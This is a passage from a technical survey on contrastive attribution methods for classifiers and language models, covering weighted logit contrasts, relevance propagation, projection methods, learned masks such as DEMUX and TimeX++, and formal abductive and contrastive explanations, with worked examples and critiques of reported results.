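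Wang and Wang found that these weaknesses matter in practice when classifying images of 200 bird species. The mean contrast divides each rival's attribution by 199, and the positive and negative values partly cancel, so the maps looked almost the same as the within-class maps. With the max contrast, the maps for the two leading species were exact negatives of each other, because each species is the other's strongest rival. This can hide a third plausible species. In one photo, the bird's head supported both the top-ranked species, the groove-billed ani, and the third-ranked, the shiny cowbird. Only the weighted contrast showed that the head favoured the cowbird.

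### The gradient of a probability

There is a quicker way to compute the weighted contrast. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), a paper on heat maps for images, gives the gradient of a softmax probability as

∂p(t)/∂x = p(t) × [∂z(t)/∂x − Σ p(j) ∂z(j)/∂x]

with the sum running over all classes, including t. Moving the term for t out of the sum turns the bracket into

(1 − p(t)) ∂z(t)/∂x − Σ p(s) ∂z(s)/∂x

where s now runs over the other classes only. The weight αₛ is p(s) rescaled so that the other classes sum to one, so p(s) = (1 − p(t)) αₛ. Substituting this gives

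∂p(t)/∂x = p(t)(1 − p(t)) × [∂z(t)/∂x − Σ αₛ ∂z(s)/∂x]

The final bracket is the weighted contrast of the gradients. The factor in front is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect their ranking. For dentist, the factor is about 0.157, and the gradient of the probability is 0.036 for "clinic", 0.229 for "teeth" and 0 for "licensed". Dividing these gradients by the factor recovers the contrasts, 0.23, 1.46 and 0. A single backward pass from the probability therefore replaces a separate pass for every class. Wang and Wang show that the same holds for gradient × input and for Grad-CAM without its final step of discarding negative values.

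The choice between logit and probability thus determines what the map explains. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes cases where the two gradients lead to radically different conclusions, including inputs that have no effect on the probability but can have effects of any size on the logits. "Licensed" is a small example. Wang and Wang complain that researchers and software often blur the distinction. Integrated gradients, for instance, was originally used to explain probabilities, but people often apply it to logits because many models in the PyTorch library leave out the softmax layer.

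When the model is nearly certain, the raw gradient is close to zero because it contains the factor p(t)(1 − p(t)), which is about 0.001 at a probability of 0.999. Taking the gradient of the log-odds, log(p(t) / (1 − p(t))), removes this factor and gives the weighted contrast.

The other caution is that the weights αₛ describe the rival classes only for the full input. Deleting "clinic" lowers the probability of dentist by 0.18, five times the drop estimated from its gradient, because accountant then overtakes surgeon as the closest rival. Integrated gradients of the probability account for this because their path starts at the blank text, where all three occupations are equally likely. They give "clinic" 0.17 and "teeth" 0.30, so "clinic" receives over a third of the total, compared with 13% under the weighted contrast. Both results are valid, but the weighted contrast describes the effect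 of small changes to the full text, while integrated gradients divide up the whole change in probability between the blank text and the full text.

### Testing the weighted contrast on images

One of Wang and Wang's bird photos shows how the weighted contrast can improve on Grad-CAM. Their network gave the photo a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross. Blurring the regions that Grad-CAM marked as evidence against albatross should have raised the albatross probability, but it fell to 0.013 because many of those regions supported both birds. When they instead blurred the regions that the weighted contrast marked as negative, the albatross probability rose to 0.835.

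Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the main experiments, also on images. For the bird species, they took photos in which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept either the positive or the negative regions of a map, blurred the rest, and measured the probability of each of the top two species relative to the other. With Grad-CAM, the averages were:

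| Regions kept | Before blurring | Within-class map | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the top species | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Against the top species | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| For the second species | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Against the second species | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The within-class map does worst in the last row. Keeping only the regions it marked as evidence against the second species made that species more likely, when it should have become less likely. With the weighted contrast, keeping the regions that favoured the second species made it clearly more likely than the first on average.

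These figures are close to the originals, in which the second species rose from 0.290 to 0.406 with the within-class map and to 0.776 with the weighted contrast. Eriksson and colleagues also confirmed the results of a test that changed the pixels slightly in the direction of each map. Changes based on the within-class or mean contrast map mainly raised the target's logit, while those based on the max or weighted contrast raised its probability and the model's accuracy. To reproduce these results, they had to correct an equation and learn from the original authors that the changes had been three times as large as the paper stated. They could not match the published heat maps, probably because the paper didn't explain how the maps were drawn.

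The comparison is less impressive than it looks because, as Eriksson and colleagues point out, a map computed from the probability should obviously do better than one computed from the logit when success is measured by the probability. They consider the real contribution to be the proof of what such a map means, since other researchers had already computed gradients from the softmax output.

The advantage also depends on the top two species having similar probabilities. In photos where the second species had a probability below 0.1, the top species had an average relative probability of 0.985. Keeping the positive regions left it at 0.981 with the within-class map and 0.979 with the weighted contrast. Keeping the negative regions still gave somewhat different values, 0.442 and 0.351 respectively.

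Their tests on vision transformers are the closest to sequence models, because these networks cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence of tokens. Grad-CAM mostly produced nonsense on these networks, with or without the contrast, probably because attention mixes information between distant patches. A token in a late layer then no longer corresponds to one place in the image. A method that traces attention back through the layers worked better, and its contrastive version separated rice from noodles in a photo of a meal. Adding contrast therefore doesn't fix a method that fails to locate the evidence.

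### Relevance maps that barely depend on the class

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a class's logit backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every part of the input has a share. A common rule splits each neuron's relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to their positive contributions. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) applied LRP to photos containing both zebras and elephants. The relevance maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were nearly identical, and each highlighted both animals. For other photos, even a map for ten classes picked at random from the network's top 100 looked much like the map for its top prediction.

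Gu and colleagues trace this to the way convolutional networks process an input. Neurons that are inactive for a given photo receive no relevance, and in a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each region, all the relevance goes to the neuron that supplied that value. The photo determines which neurons these are, regardless of the class being explained. The class affects only how the logit is divided at the top of the network, and this difference largely disappears as the relevance is passed back to the input.

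Their solution is to compute a second map for the opposite of the class and subtract it:

R(contrastive) = max(0, R(class) − R(opposite))

The opposite of "zebra" is constructed in two ways. One spreads the zebra score evenly over all the other classes and propagates it from there. The other reverses the signs of zebra's own weights in the last layer. Both versions start with the same total score, so the maps are on the same scale and the shared parts cancel. On the mixed photos, the contrastive map for "zebra" showed only zebras, even when a herd of each animal was present.

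The two constructions make slightly different comparisons. Spreading the score evenly resembles the mean contrast, so a very implausible class has as much influence as a close rival. Reversing the weights doesn't involve the other classes, so it contrasts the evidence for zebra with the evidence against it, rather than zebra with elephant. Both constructions also discard negative values, so neither shows what counts in favour of the alternatives.

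The measured improvement was modest. Gu and colleagues covered the highest-scoring spot on each map with a patch of average pixels and recorded how far the class's activation fell. On VGG16, one of their two networks, the drop was 0.371 with ordinary LRP, 0.384 or 0.391 with the contrastive versions, and 0.448 with guided backpropagation, an older gradient method. This test measures the effect on only one class, so it may miss much of what contrastive maps are meant to show. A more important limitation is that the contrastive maps for similar classes still looked similar, and those are the classes for which people most need to see a difference.

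### Removing what two classes share

Instead of subtracting maps, one can remove the shared information inside the network. Jacovi and colleagues do this at the last layer. With w for a class's weights and h for the vector that represents the input, the gap between fact and foil is u · h, where

u = w(fact) − w(foil)

Any part of h at right angles to u adds equally to both logits, so it can't affect the choice between them. Projecting h onto u removes all such parts:

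C(h) = (u uᵀ / uᵀu) h

The projected vector has the same number of dimensions as the original, so it can go through the same final layer, but it keeps only the information that separates the two classes. The gap between them doesn't change, since u · C(h) = u · h.

To measure what a feature contributes, they remove it from the input or from h and compare the probability of the fact relative to the foil before (p) and after (q):

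δ = p(fact) / (p(fact) + p(foil)) − q(fact) / (q(fact) + q(foil))

In the dentist example, deleting "clinic" gives a δ of 0 against surgeon and 0.25 against accountant, while deleting "teeth" gives 0.32 and 0.03. The 0.03 is low even though "teeth" contributes a quarter of the logit gap between dentist and accountant. Without "teeth", the model would still give dentist a much higher probability than accountant, so the relative probability barely changes.

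Jacovi and colleagues used this measure on a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral. Earlier research showed that such models tend to predict entailment when all the content words of the second sentence also appear in the first. Jacovi and colleagues removed the traces of this word overlap from h and found a δ of 0.433 for entailment against neutral, but only 0.006 for entailment against contradiction. This difference makes sense because a sentence can contradict another while using the same words. Among examples with full overlap, the model predicted contradiction 29% of the time and neutral only 6%. A within-class attribution would show that overlap raises the entailment score, but not that it mainly favors entailment over neutral.

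They also studied a classifier that predicts occupations from biographies. When it predicted "paralegal", hiding names and pronouns reduced its preference for that label over "attorney" by 10.5 percentage points on average. The reduction was 1.2 points when the alternative was "accountant" and close to zero when it was "composer". In the data, 9% of paralegals were men, compared with 62% of attorneys. This suggests that the model used signs of gender mainly to separate two otherwise similar jobs.

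The small values are harder to interpret. Removing word overlap erases only traces that a linear model could detect, so a low δ may mean that the information was present in another form. The removal also acts on the last layer, and Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier layer might already have used the feature.

### From a few classes to a whole vocabulary

A language model can be viewed as a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, one for each possible next token. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) argues that within-class attributions work badly here because choosing a word involves many decisions at once, such as its part of speech, number, tense and meaning. The paper adapts gradient × input, the size of the gradient and occlusion to explain the difference in score between the predicted token and a foil, an alternative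 token the model could have predicted.

The main example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input gives most of the credit to "from", since a verb ending in "-ing" has to follow it, but this doesn't explain the choice of verb. When the attribution is for choosing "barking" over "crying", the credit goes to "dog", and when it is for choosing "barking" over "walking", the credit goes to "stop".

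Yin and Neubig tested their explanations on pairs of sentences that differ by one word, where grammar determines which earlier word should matter. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Contrastive explanations generally ranked the deciding word higher than within-class explanations did, and the within-class explanations sometimes did no better than random scores. For most methods, the advantage of contrastive explanations grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. Because the test measures agreement with grammar, it could give a low score to a faithful explanation of a model that relies on the wrong word.

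Ten graduate students in machine learning also guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Gradient × input raised this to 64.0%, or 65.6% in its contrastive form, and occlusion raised it to 63.1%, or 64.6% in its contrastive form. The benefit of contrast was statistically significant but less than two percentage points. Contrast improved the students' opinion of occlusion much more than their accuracy with it. They called occlusion helpful in 47% of cases without contrast and 65% with it.

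With so many possible foils, it would help to know which ones a model rules out using the same evidence. Yin and Neubig computed contrasts with the 10,000 most common tokens and grouped the foils whose maps were similar. When the target was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and similar words, which suggests that GPT-2 uses similar context to rule them all out. A classifier with hundreds of classes could also be summarised with one explanation per group of foils.

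### How much contrast changes in text classifiers

Classifiers with few labels are a less favourable case for contrastive attribution. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) compared within-class and contrastive maps for nine models that sort biographies into five medical occupations. The correlations between the word rankings in the two maps were 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa models, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. In a task with only positive and negative reviews, the two kinds of map were almost identical.

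The within-class and contrastive maps were more alike when the model was more certain of its answer, which fits what Eriksson and colleagues found for photos with no close rival class. In the dentist example, the contrast with accountant, a distant rival, ranks the three words in the same order as the within-class attribution, but the top word drops to zero in the contrast with surgeon, a close one. An average correlation over a test set can therefore hide the few close decisions where the contrast matters. Eberle and colleagues give one such case, a nurse's biography in which "worked" scored highest in the within-class map and "abortion" in the contrastive one.

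Eberle and colleagues also asked people to mark the words that explained each label. Annotators marked eight words on average when asked why someone was, say, a surgeon, but only four when asked why a surgeon rather than a physician. For one surgeon, they marked "medical degree" only in answer to the first question. Otherwise the choices agreed about as well between the two questions as within each, and contrastive maps were no closer to the human answers than within-class maps. The researchers conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively by default, contrary to what the philosophers' account suggests. But the annotators were justifying labels they had been given, not asking about a prediction that surprised them.

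*Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) contrasts classes through the baseline rather than the output. It explains the score of one class, but measures the network's internal activations relative to those of reference texts to which the model assigns almost no probability of that class. It multiplies each difference by the gradient and by the attention that the token receives, then sums the results over all layers. For the review "It is very slow", it correctly gave "slow" the highest score for the negative class, whereas an earlier method without references missed the word. In the paper's tests, references from other classes gave the best results and references from the same class the worst, which supports the idea that the subtraction removes what the classes share.

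Contrast-CAT did better than 11 other methods on four sets of reviews. However, it builds many maps for each text and keeps those whose top words, when removed, lower the probability most. The evaluation also removed words and measured the change in probability, which gave the method a built-in advantage. Contrast-CAT still attributes a single class's score, so its maps do not show why the classifier chose class P rather than a foil Q that the reader chooses.

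### Support for one class and suppression of the other

A contrast of 1.5 for "teeth" could arise in several ways. The word might raise the dentist logit, lower the surgeon logit or do both. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, separate these effects by splitting each contrast into support for the target and suppression of the foil:

contrast = support + suppression, where support = φᵢ(target) and suppression = −φᵢ(foil)

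| | Support for dentist | Suppression of surgeon | Contrast | Suppression of accountant | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| licensed | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| clinic | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| teeth | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

A feature with large support and an equally large negative suppression is shared evidence. For example, "clinic" raises the dentist and surgeon logits equally, so its contrast is zero. A contrast of zero alone does not distinguish "clinic" from a word that the model ignores. When dentist is compared with accountant, "clinic" raises the dentist logit and lowers the accountant logit.

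Visser and colleagues apply this to images, using visual concepts rather than pixels as features. They break down the activations in a late layer of a network into ten recurring patterns per class, then use integrated gradients to attribute the logit gap to these patterns. For photos of beagles, they compared the English foxhound, a similar dog, with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often. Several important beagle concepts raised the foxhound logit almost as much as the beagle logit, so they contributed little to the gap. One concept raised the foxhound logit more, although an ordinary importance ranking would have listed it as a feature of beagles. More concepts clearly favoured beagle when the alternative was the ridgeback, which may help explain why the network confuses beagles with foxhounds more often.

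Visser and colleagues then removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This moved the gap between the logits in the predicted direction, and by more than removing random concepts did. The contrastive ranking also did better than ordinary importance, especially for concepts that favoured the foil. Because the ten patterns only approximate the network's activations, they trust the order and sign of the scores more than their exact size. The approach should also work for sequences if someone can extract meaningful patterns from them.

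Support and suppression each depend on a single logit, which gives the split a weakness that the contrast doesn't have. Adding −3 to every logit whenever "clinic" appears changes its support for dentist from 2.0 to −1.0 and its suppression of surgeon from −2.0 to 1.0. The contrast is still zero and the probabilities are the same, but "clinic" now looks like evidence against both occupations. For the same reason, we can't determine from the model's decisions whether "teeth" mainly supports dentist or mainly suppresses surgeon. Subtracting the average of all the logits from each one before splitting cancels any function added equally to all of them, but the result then depends on which other classes the model has.

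### Shared evidence and the choice of foil

A contrast with one foil can hide most of what a model relies on. For example, a classifier that sorts medical reports into pneumonia, bronchitis and healthy might recognise both illnesses partly from the name of the hospital's lung ward. A hospital would want to know about this shortcut. It would not appear in the contrast between pneumonia and bronchitis, but it would appear in a contrast with healthy, just as "clinic" appears when the foil is accountant.

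A full set of contrasts with one fixed class therefore captures everything that affects the probabilities, since these depend only on the gaps between logits. A feature that scores zero in every contrast, as "licensed" does, plays no part in any of the model's choices. However, the full set omits the overall level of the logits. Logits of 3.5 and 2.0 have the same gap as −10.0 and −11.5, though the low values might mean that the input is unlike anything in the training data. If Srinivas and Fleuret are right that logits reflect how typical an input is of each class, the contrasts omit information that would help detect unusual inputs.

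In practice, people look at one or two contrasts, so the foil largely determines what they learn. The runner-up is a natural default for a correct prediction. For an error, Jacovi and colleagues use the correct label as the foil, even if the model ranked it low. Eriksson and colleagues suggest the same comparison when a single wrong class dominates and the weighted contrast adds little. Methods that learn a mask to isolate what is unique to one class also require this choice, because a feature is unique only relative to some set of alternatives.

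A suitable foil may be hard to find when the classes are tokens. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain language models' mistakes on four benchmarks by attributing the gap between the first wrong token and a better alternative. They accepted an alternative only if substituting it steered the response back toward a correct answer and if its logit was at least 1 below that of the wrong token. An alternative that met both conditions existed for only 17% of failures on long tasks with software tools and for 41% of failures in mathematics. Even among these cases, the attributions were informative for only some failures.

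A classifier with a fixed list of labels removes the need to search for a foil (the alternative class), but the contrast may still be uninformative. The deciding evidence may be spread thinly over hundreds of tokens, or may lie in a combination of words that per-token scores cannot express. Contrastive attribution also depends on the baseline, as within-class attribution does. Comparing maps for several foils can reveal some of these failures. Judging whether a contrastive map is right requires tests that measure both classes' scores, because evidence shared by the classes would also improve the result of a test based on only one.

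## Masks and minimal feature sets that single out a class

Within-class and contrastive attribution both give every feature a score. Another approach is to find a part of the sequence that preserves the model's decision when the rest changes. Researchers usually approximate this part by learning a mask. For some models, they can instead compute minimal sets of features that are logically guaranteed to preserve the decision.

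### Learning a mask

A mask gives each time step a number between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves the reading alone, and a value of 0 swaps it for something uninformative. Dynamask, the method that Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) present in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, takes its replacements from neighbouring readings. One version is

x̃(t) = m(t) × x(t) + (1 − m(t)) × μ(t)

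where m(t) is the mask value and μ(t) is the average reading in a window around t. If a reading is 10 and the two readings on either side of it are all 4, the average is 5.2, and a mask value of 0.25 turns the 10 into 6.4. Other versions blur the signal or average only past readings.

The altered recording then goes through the classifier, and gradient descent adjusts the mask to reduce a loss. The first part of the loss compares the class probabilities before and after the change:

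error = −Σ p(c) log p̃(c), with the sum running over all classes c

This term alone would favour a mask of all ones, which leaves the input unchanged. A second term therefore compares the sorted mask values with a list in which a chosen fraction are 1 and the rest are 0. As the user gradually raises this fraction, features appear in the mask roughly in order of importance.

Since the loss depends only on probabilities, the mask avoids the ambiguity of single logits. But it has to preserve the probabilities of all the classes, so it doesn't isolate what favours one class. In the dentist example, it would have to keep "clinic" as well as "teeth", because deleting "clinic" raises the probability of accountant from 0.01 to 0.23. Like integrated gradients, the mask also can't assign importance to a reading that equals its replacement, such as one in a flat stretch.

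### One map per class

Doddaiah and colleagues designed DEMUX to highlight only the time steps that matter uniquely to the predicted class. It learns a separate map θ for every class, with values from −1 (evidence against the class) to 1 (evidence for it).

DEMUX takes its replacement values from real recordings. It sorts a background dataset into clusters and finds the clusters nearest to and farthest from the recording in question. For each class, it draws one series from each of these two clusters, and occasionally tries a different series to see whether it works better. The altered recording is

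x̃ = θ × x + (1 − θ) × r + a little random noise

where r is the far series at time steps with θ ≥ 0 and the near series at the others. The aim is to show the classifier only realistic values. For positive θ, the formula does blend two real series. For negative θ it overshoots: at θ = −1 it gives 2r − x, which may be unlike anything in the data.

The loss has five terms:

- The first keeps the class probabilities close to the originals when DEMUX applies the predicted class's map.
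- The second pushes up the probability of each other class when DEMUX applies that class's map.
- The third keeps the average size of the map values small.
- The fourth penalises jumps between neighbouring time steps.
- The fifth, called shared saliency deletion, reduces the predicted class's value at time steps that also matter to other classes.

Because of the first two terms, the predicted class's map shows what preserves the current decision, while the other maps show what would make a different class more likely. In logit-difference attribution, by contrast, the two maps measure the same thing for two classes, so subtracting one from the other has a clear meaning.

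The fifth term weights each of the other classes' maps by that class's probability. If the classifier gives a recording probabilities of 0.88 for chicken, 0.11 for pork and 0.01 for turkey, a time step with the value 1 in all three maps would lose only 0.12 of its importance for chicken. Wang and Wang's weighted contrast would remove all of that time step's importance, because its weights for the other classes sum to one.

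The printed formula for this term is also puzzling:

penalty = (1/k) × (θ(z) − |Σ [θ(z) − p(i) θ(i)]|)², with the sum running over the classes i other than the predicted class z

If the bars mean an absolute value at each time step, the formula works as described for two classes. But with the three meats, a time step that matters only to chicken contributes (1 − 2)² = 1 before the division by k, while one that matters equally to all three contributes (1 − 1.88)² = 0.77. The time step unique to chicken would therefore get the larger penalty. The published code may differ from the formula.

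Learned masks can vary between runs and between training steps. DEMUX reduces this variation by storing every map that leaves the predicted class unchanged and averaging the last ten or more.

### How DEMUX performed

Doddaiah and colleagues tested DEMUX against nine other methods on five datasets with 3 to 10 classes each, including heartbeats (ECG5000), the power consumption of appliances (ACSF1) and spectra of meat (MEAT). For each dataset, they explained a recurrent network and an FCN. They expand FCN as "fully connected network", but the benchmark they cite uses it to mean a fully convolutional network.

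The main score is the area under an insertion curve minus the area under a deletion curve. It is high when adding the top-ranked time steps quickly raises the predicted class's probability and removing them quickly lowers it. A second measure is the overlap between the predicted class's map and another class's map. At each threshold from 0 to 1, the number of time steps that exceed the threshold in both maps is divided by the number that exceed it in either, and the overlap is the area under the resulting curve. A higher score and a lower overlap are better.

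| Network and dataset | DEMUX score | DEMUX overlap | Dynamask score | Dynamask overlap | Best score among the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ECG5000 | 0.78 | 0.24% | 0.69 | 7.41% | 0.84 (LEFTIST) |
| Convolutional, PLANE | 0.71 | 4.31% | 0.25 | 3.23% | 0.50 (LIME) |
| Convolutional, TRACE | 0.52 | 2.44% | 0.23 | 4.54% | 0.52 (SHAP) |
| Convolutional, ACSF1 | 0.45 | 2.11% | 0.13 | 1.62% | 0.19 (LIME) |
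| Convolutional, MEAT | 0.58 | 2.46% | 0.05 | 0.27% | 0.36 (LEFTIST) |
| Recurrent, ECG5000 | 0.81 | 0.01% | −0.35 | 1.14% | 0.80 (LEFTIST) |
| Recurrent, PLANE | 0.42 | 9.16% | 0.02 | 0.22% | 0.36 (LEFTIST) |
| Recurrent, TRACE | 0.25 | 4.52% | 0.77 | 0.50% | 0.92 (SHAP) |
| Recurrent, ACSF1 | 0.15 | 2.43% | 0.13 | 5.43% | 0.14 (LEFTIST, RISE) |
| Recurrent, MEAT | 0.75 | 1.81% | −0.57 | 0.30% | 0.72 (LEFTIST) |

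LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. LEFTIST alters whole segments, and RISE sets random time steps to zero.

With the convolutional network, DEMUX clearly leads on PLANE, ACSF1 and MEAT, but LEFTIST beats it on ECG5000 and SHAP ties with it on TRACE. DEMUX's leads are much smaller with the recurrent network. On TRACE with that network, DEMUX scores only 0.25, and seven of the nine other methods score higher. SHAP reaches 0.92, and LEFTIST beats DEMUX on both measures, with a score of 0.91 and an overlap of 2.16%.

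Dynamask has less overlap than DEMUX on three of the five datasets with each network. Doddaiah and colleagues call Dynamask "competitive" on three datasets and suggest that its low overlap comes at the expense of its score. The scoring also gives DEMUX an advantage, because the test deletes a time step by replacing it with the average of the farthest cluster, and DEMUX learned its positive values using a series from that cluster.

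They also report that DEMUX is more consistent than the alternatives. The standard deviation of its score over five runs never exceeded 0.012, but with the convolutional network, Dynamask's scores varied slightly less on average. A stable score doesn't guarantee a stable map, since two different maps can score equally well.

### Is low overlap evidence of faithfulness?

DEMUX trains its maps to have little overlap, so their low overlap is weak evidence that they are faithful. Doddaiah and colleagues describe the low overlap as expected. A method could also achieve zero overlap by assigning random, separate stretches of the sequence to each class.

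Maps can have little overlap and still be poor. With the recurrent network on MEAT, Dynamask's overlap was 0.30%, but its score was −0.57, which is worse than random. A random ranking would score about zero, because adding random time steps to the replacement series and removing random time steps from the original produce the same mixtures on average.

Faithful maps may also need to overlap. Suppose a classifier separates two kinds of heartbeat only by the height of one peak, with tall peaks indicating one class and short peaks the other. The peak is the only evidence for either class, so both maps should highlight it. A penalty on overlap would reduce the importance assigned to the peak or move that importance to time steps that the classifier ignores. The classes share evidence only if the same value supports both, but a measure of overlapping positions also counts cases like this one,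 where different values at the same position support different classes.

A map made for one class can also make that class look more certain than it is. *Don't be fooled* (2023) shows that class-dependent methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do this by hiding the features that support other classes. The pattern of highlighted positions can also reveal the class, as it partly did in Jacovi and Goldberg's news task. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), a classifier given only binary masks of small photographs, without any pixel values, was almost 80% accurate, compared with 85% for full images. Neither paper tested DEMUX, but a method that pushes classes' maps apart seems at least as exposed to this problem.

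The best evidence for the shared-saliency term is that the insertion and deletion score fell when Doddaiah and colleagues removed only this term from DEMUX, so separating the maps apparently helped to rank the time steps. They ran this experiment only on ACSF1. In their case study, DEMUX highlighted three short stretches of the chicken recording, while the other methods highlighted much more of it. This result is less informative because the published figure compares chicken with turkey, which had a probability of 1%, and leaves out pork, the closest competing class.

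### Training a network to produce masks

Dynamask and DEMUX run a new optimisation for every recording. One can instead train a second network to produce masks for any input, so that most of the computation happens only once. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) do this for DNA in *What You Read is What You Classify*, adapting a method designed for images.

The classifier takes 1,500-letter DNA sequences, split into six-letter tokens, and identifies the source organism's superkingdom (4 classes), phylum (55) and genus (1,878). The explainer network returns one mask per class. Each mask value multiplies a token's embedding, shortening it without changing its direction.

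The explainer's loss has four terms. Two of them favour masks that let the classifier predict the correct classes from the revealed part of the sequence and make its predictions as uncertain as possible from the hidden part alone. The other two limit how much of the sequence the mask reveals and favour unbroken stretches. A completely masked sequence should also give roughly equal probabilities for all classes. This failed at first because the classifier averages over all tokens at the end, so Berman and colleagues applied the mask again just before that average.

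They measured balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, on 103,638 test sequences:

| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.67% |
| Masked sequence | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
| Inverted mask | 46.70% | 28.21% | 5.71% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42% | 52.6% | 40.86% |
| Rounded mask, inverted | 44.85% | 26.20% | 4.92% |

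The masks keep more useful information than they hide, but the high accuracy in the second row depends partly on tokens with low mask values, which a reader would take to be unimportant. When rounding removes these tokens, accuracy at the phylum level falls from 95.51% to 52.6%. The rounded mask also keeps about two-thirds of all tokens, which gives it an advantage over its inverse regardless of which tokens it selects. A comparison with random masks of the same size would be fairer. The hidden tokens also carry some information, since they give a balanced accuracy of 26%, compared with about 2% for guessing among 55 phyla.

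The explainer's main benefit is speed. LIME took an average of 26 seconds per sequence for each of the three levels, or about three months for the whole test set without parallel computing. The explainer took 15 hours and 40 minutes to train and then produced all the masks in 20 minutes.

These masks are within-class explanations in practice. The loss keeps the masks of the wrong classes small, but it doesn't reward a mask for separating one genus from a close relative. Two related genera could have the same mask, and the loss would not penalize the overlap.

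### Joining masks to counterfactuals

A counterfactual is an altered input that the classifier assigns to a different class. It can directly answer a contrastive question, such as why an input was classified as A rather than B, because the user can choose B as the target. For a neural network, however, tiny changes scattered over a recording may be enough to change the predicted class without revealing any meaningful pattern.

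Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, try to prevent this by allowing changes only inside a mask. Their method, TimeX++, builds on the information bottleneck, the principle of keeping as little of the input as possible while still being able to predict the output. In symbols, it looks for a part X′ of the recording X that minimises

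I(X; X′) − α I(X′; Y)

where Y is the predicted class, I measures how much two quantities reveal about each other, and α sets the trade-off. These amounts of information are too hard to compute for long recordings. TimeX++ replaces the first with a penalty on the mask's size and the second with a check on the classifier's output.

For an attribution, one network selects the time steps to keep and another fills in the rest to produce a realistic recording, which the classifier should assign to the original class. For a counterfactual, the generator produces a change E, and the new recording is

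X + M ⊙ E

where M is the mask and ⊙ multiplies the two time step by time step. A time step with M = 0 therefore can't change.

With a transformer as the classifier, TimeX++ had the best result in 9 of 12 comparisons, which used three measures on each of four artificial datasets with known important time steps. On FreqShapes, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.891, against 0.832 for its predecessor TimeX, 0.752 for integrated gradients and 0.220 for Dynamask. When the classifier was a convolutional network, integrated gradients did better than TimeX++ on the same data, at 0.991 against 0.913.

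The counterfactual results involve a similar trade-off. For heart recordings, TimeX++ reached the chosen class 85% of the time and changed only 8% of the recording. AB-CF, which swaps in segments from other recordings, always reached the chosen class but changed 70%. However, TimeX++ made larger changes, and its squared distance from the original was 0.767, compared with 0.303 for AB-CF. On this measure, TimeX++ had higher distances than both AB-CF and CoMTE, a similar method, on three of six datasets, although Zheng and colleagues describe its distances as substantially lower than theirs.

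They also argue that the counterfactuals verify the attributions causally. This seems too strong, because TimeX++ trains in one mode at a time and uses a sparser mask for counterfactuals. A successful counterfactual shows that changing the time steps in its own mask can change the class, but not that the attribution mask was right. The noise test is more convincing. On two artificial datasets, more than 80% of the counterfactuals stayed in the target class after random noise was added to half the time steps, which suggests that they don't depend on fragile details.

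Once trained, TimeX++ produced attributions for recordings of brain activity about 1,800 times as fast as Dynamask, but it first needed 3 to 15 minutes of training for each split of the data.

### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

A learned mask has only been through the replacements that the optimiser happened to try. Formal explanations instead cover every possible replacement. Let v be the input and c its class:

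- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the class. If those features keep their values from v, the classifier returns c whatever values the others take.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the class. With every other feature fixed, at least one combination of new values for the set gives a class other than c.

"Minimal" means that no feature can be dropped from the set, not that the set is the smallest available.

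In the dentist example, suppose that each word can be kept or deleted and that a tie doesn't count as dentist. "Teeth" is then the only abductive explanation. If it is kept, the decision is dentist no matter which other words are deleted, and if it is deleted, dentist and surgeon always tie. "Clinic" has the highest within-class attribution but isn't needed. "Licensed" can never appear in a minimal set, because deleting it never changes the decision.

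Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A minimal hitting set is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with each of the others. An abductive explanation must share a feature with every contrastive one, because otherwise one could change the class by changing the contrastive features while holding the abductive ones fixed, and the abductive set would not guarantee the class.

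"Contrastive" has a weaker meaning here than in "why P rather than Q?", because a change to any other class counts. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) notes that it is simple to require a change to a specific class Q instead. The matching abductive set then guarantees only that the predicted class is not Q, which is enough to answer "why P rather than Q?"

### A four-letter example

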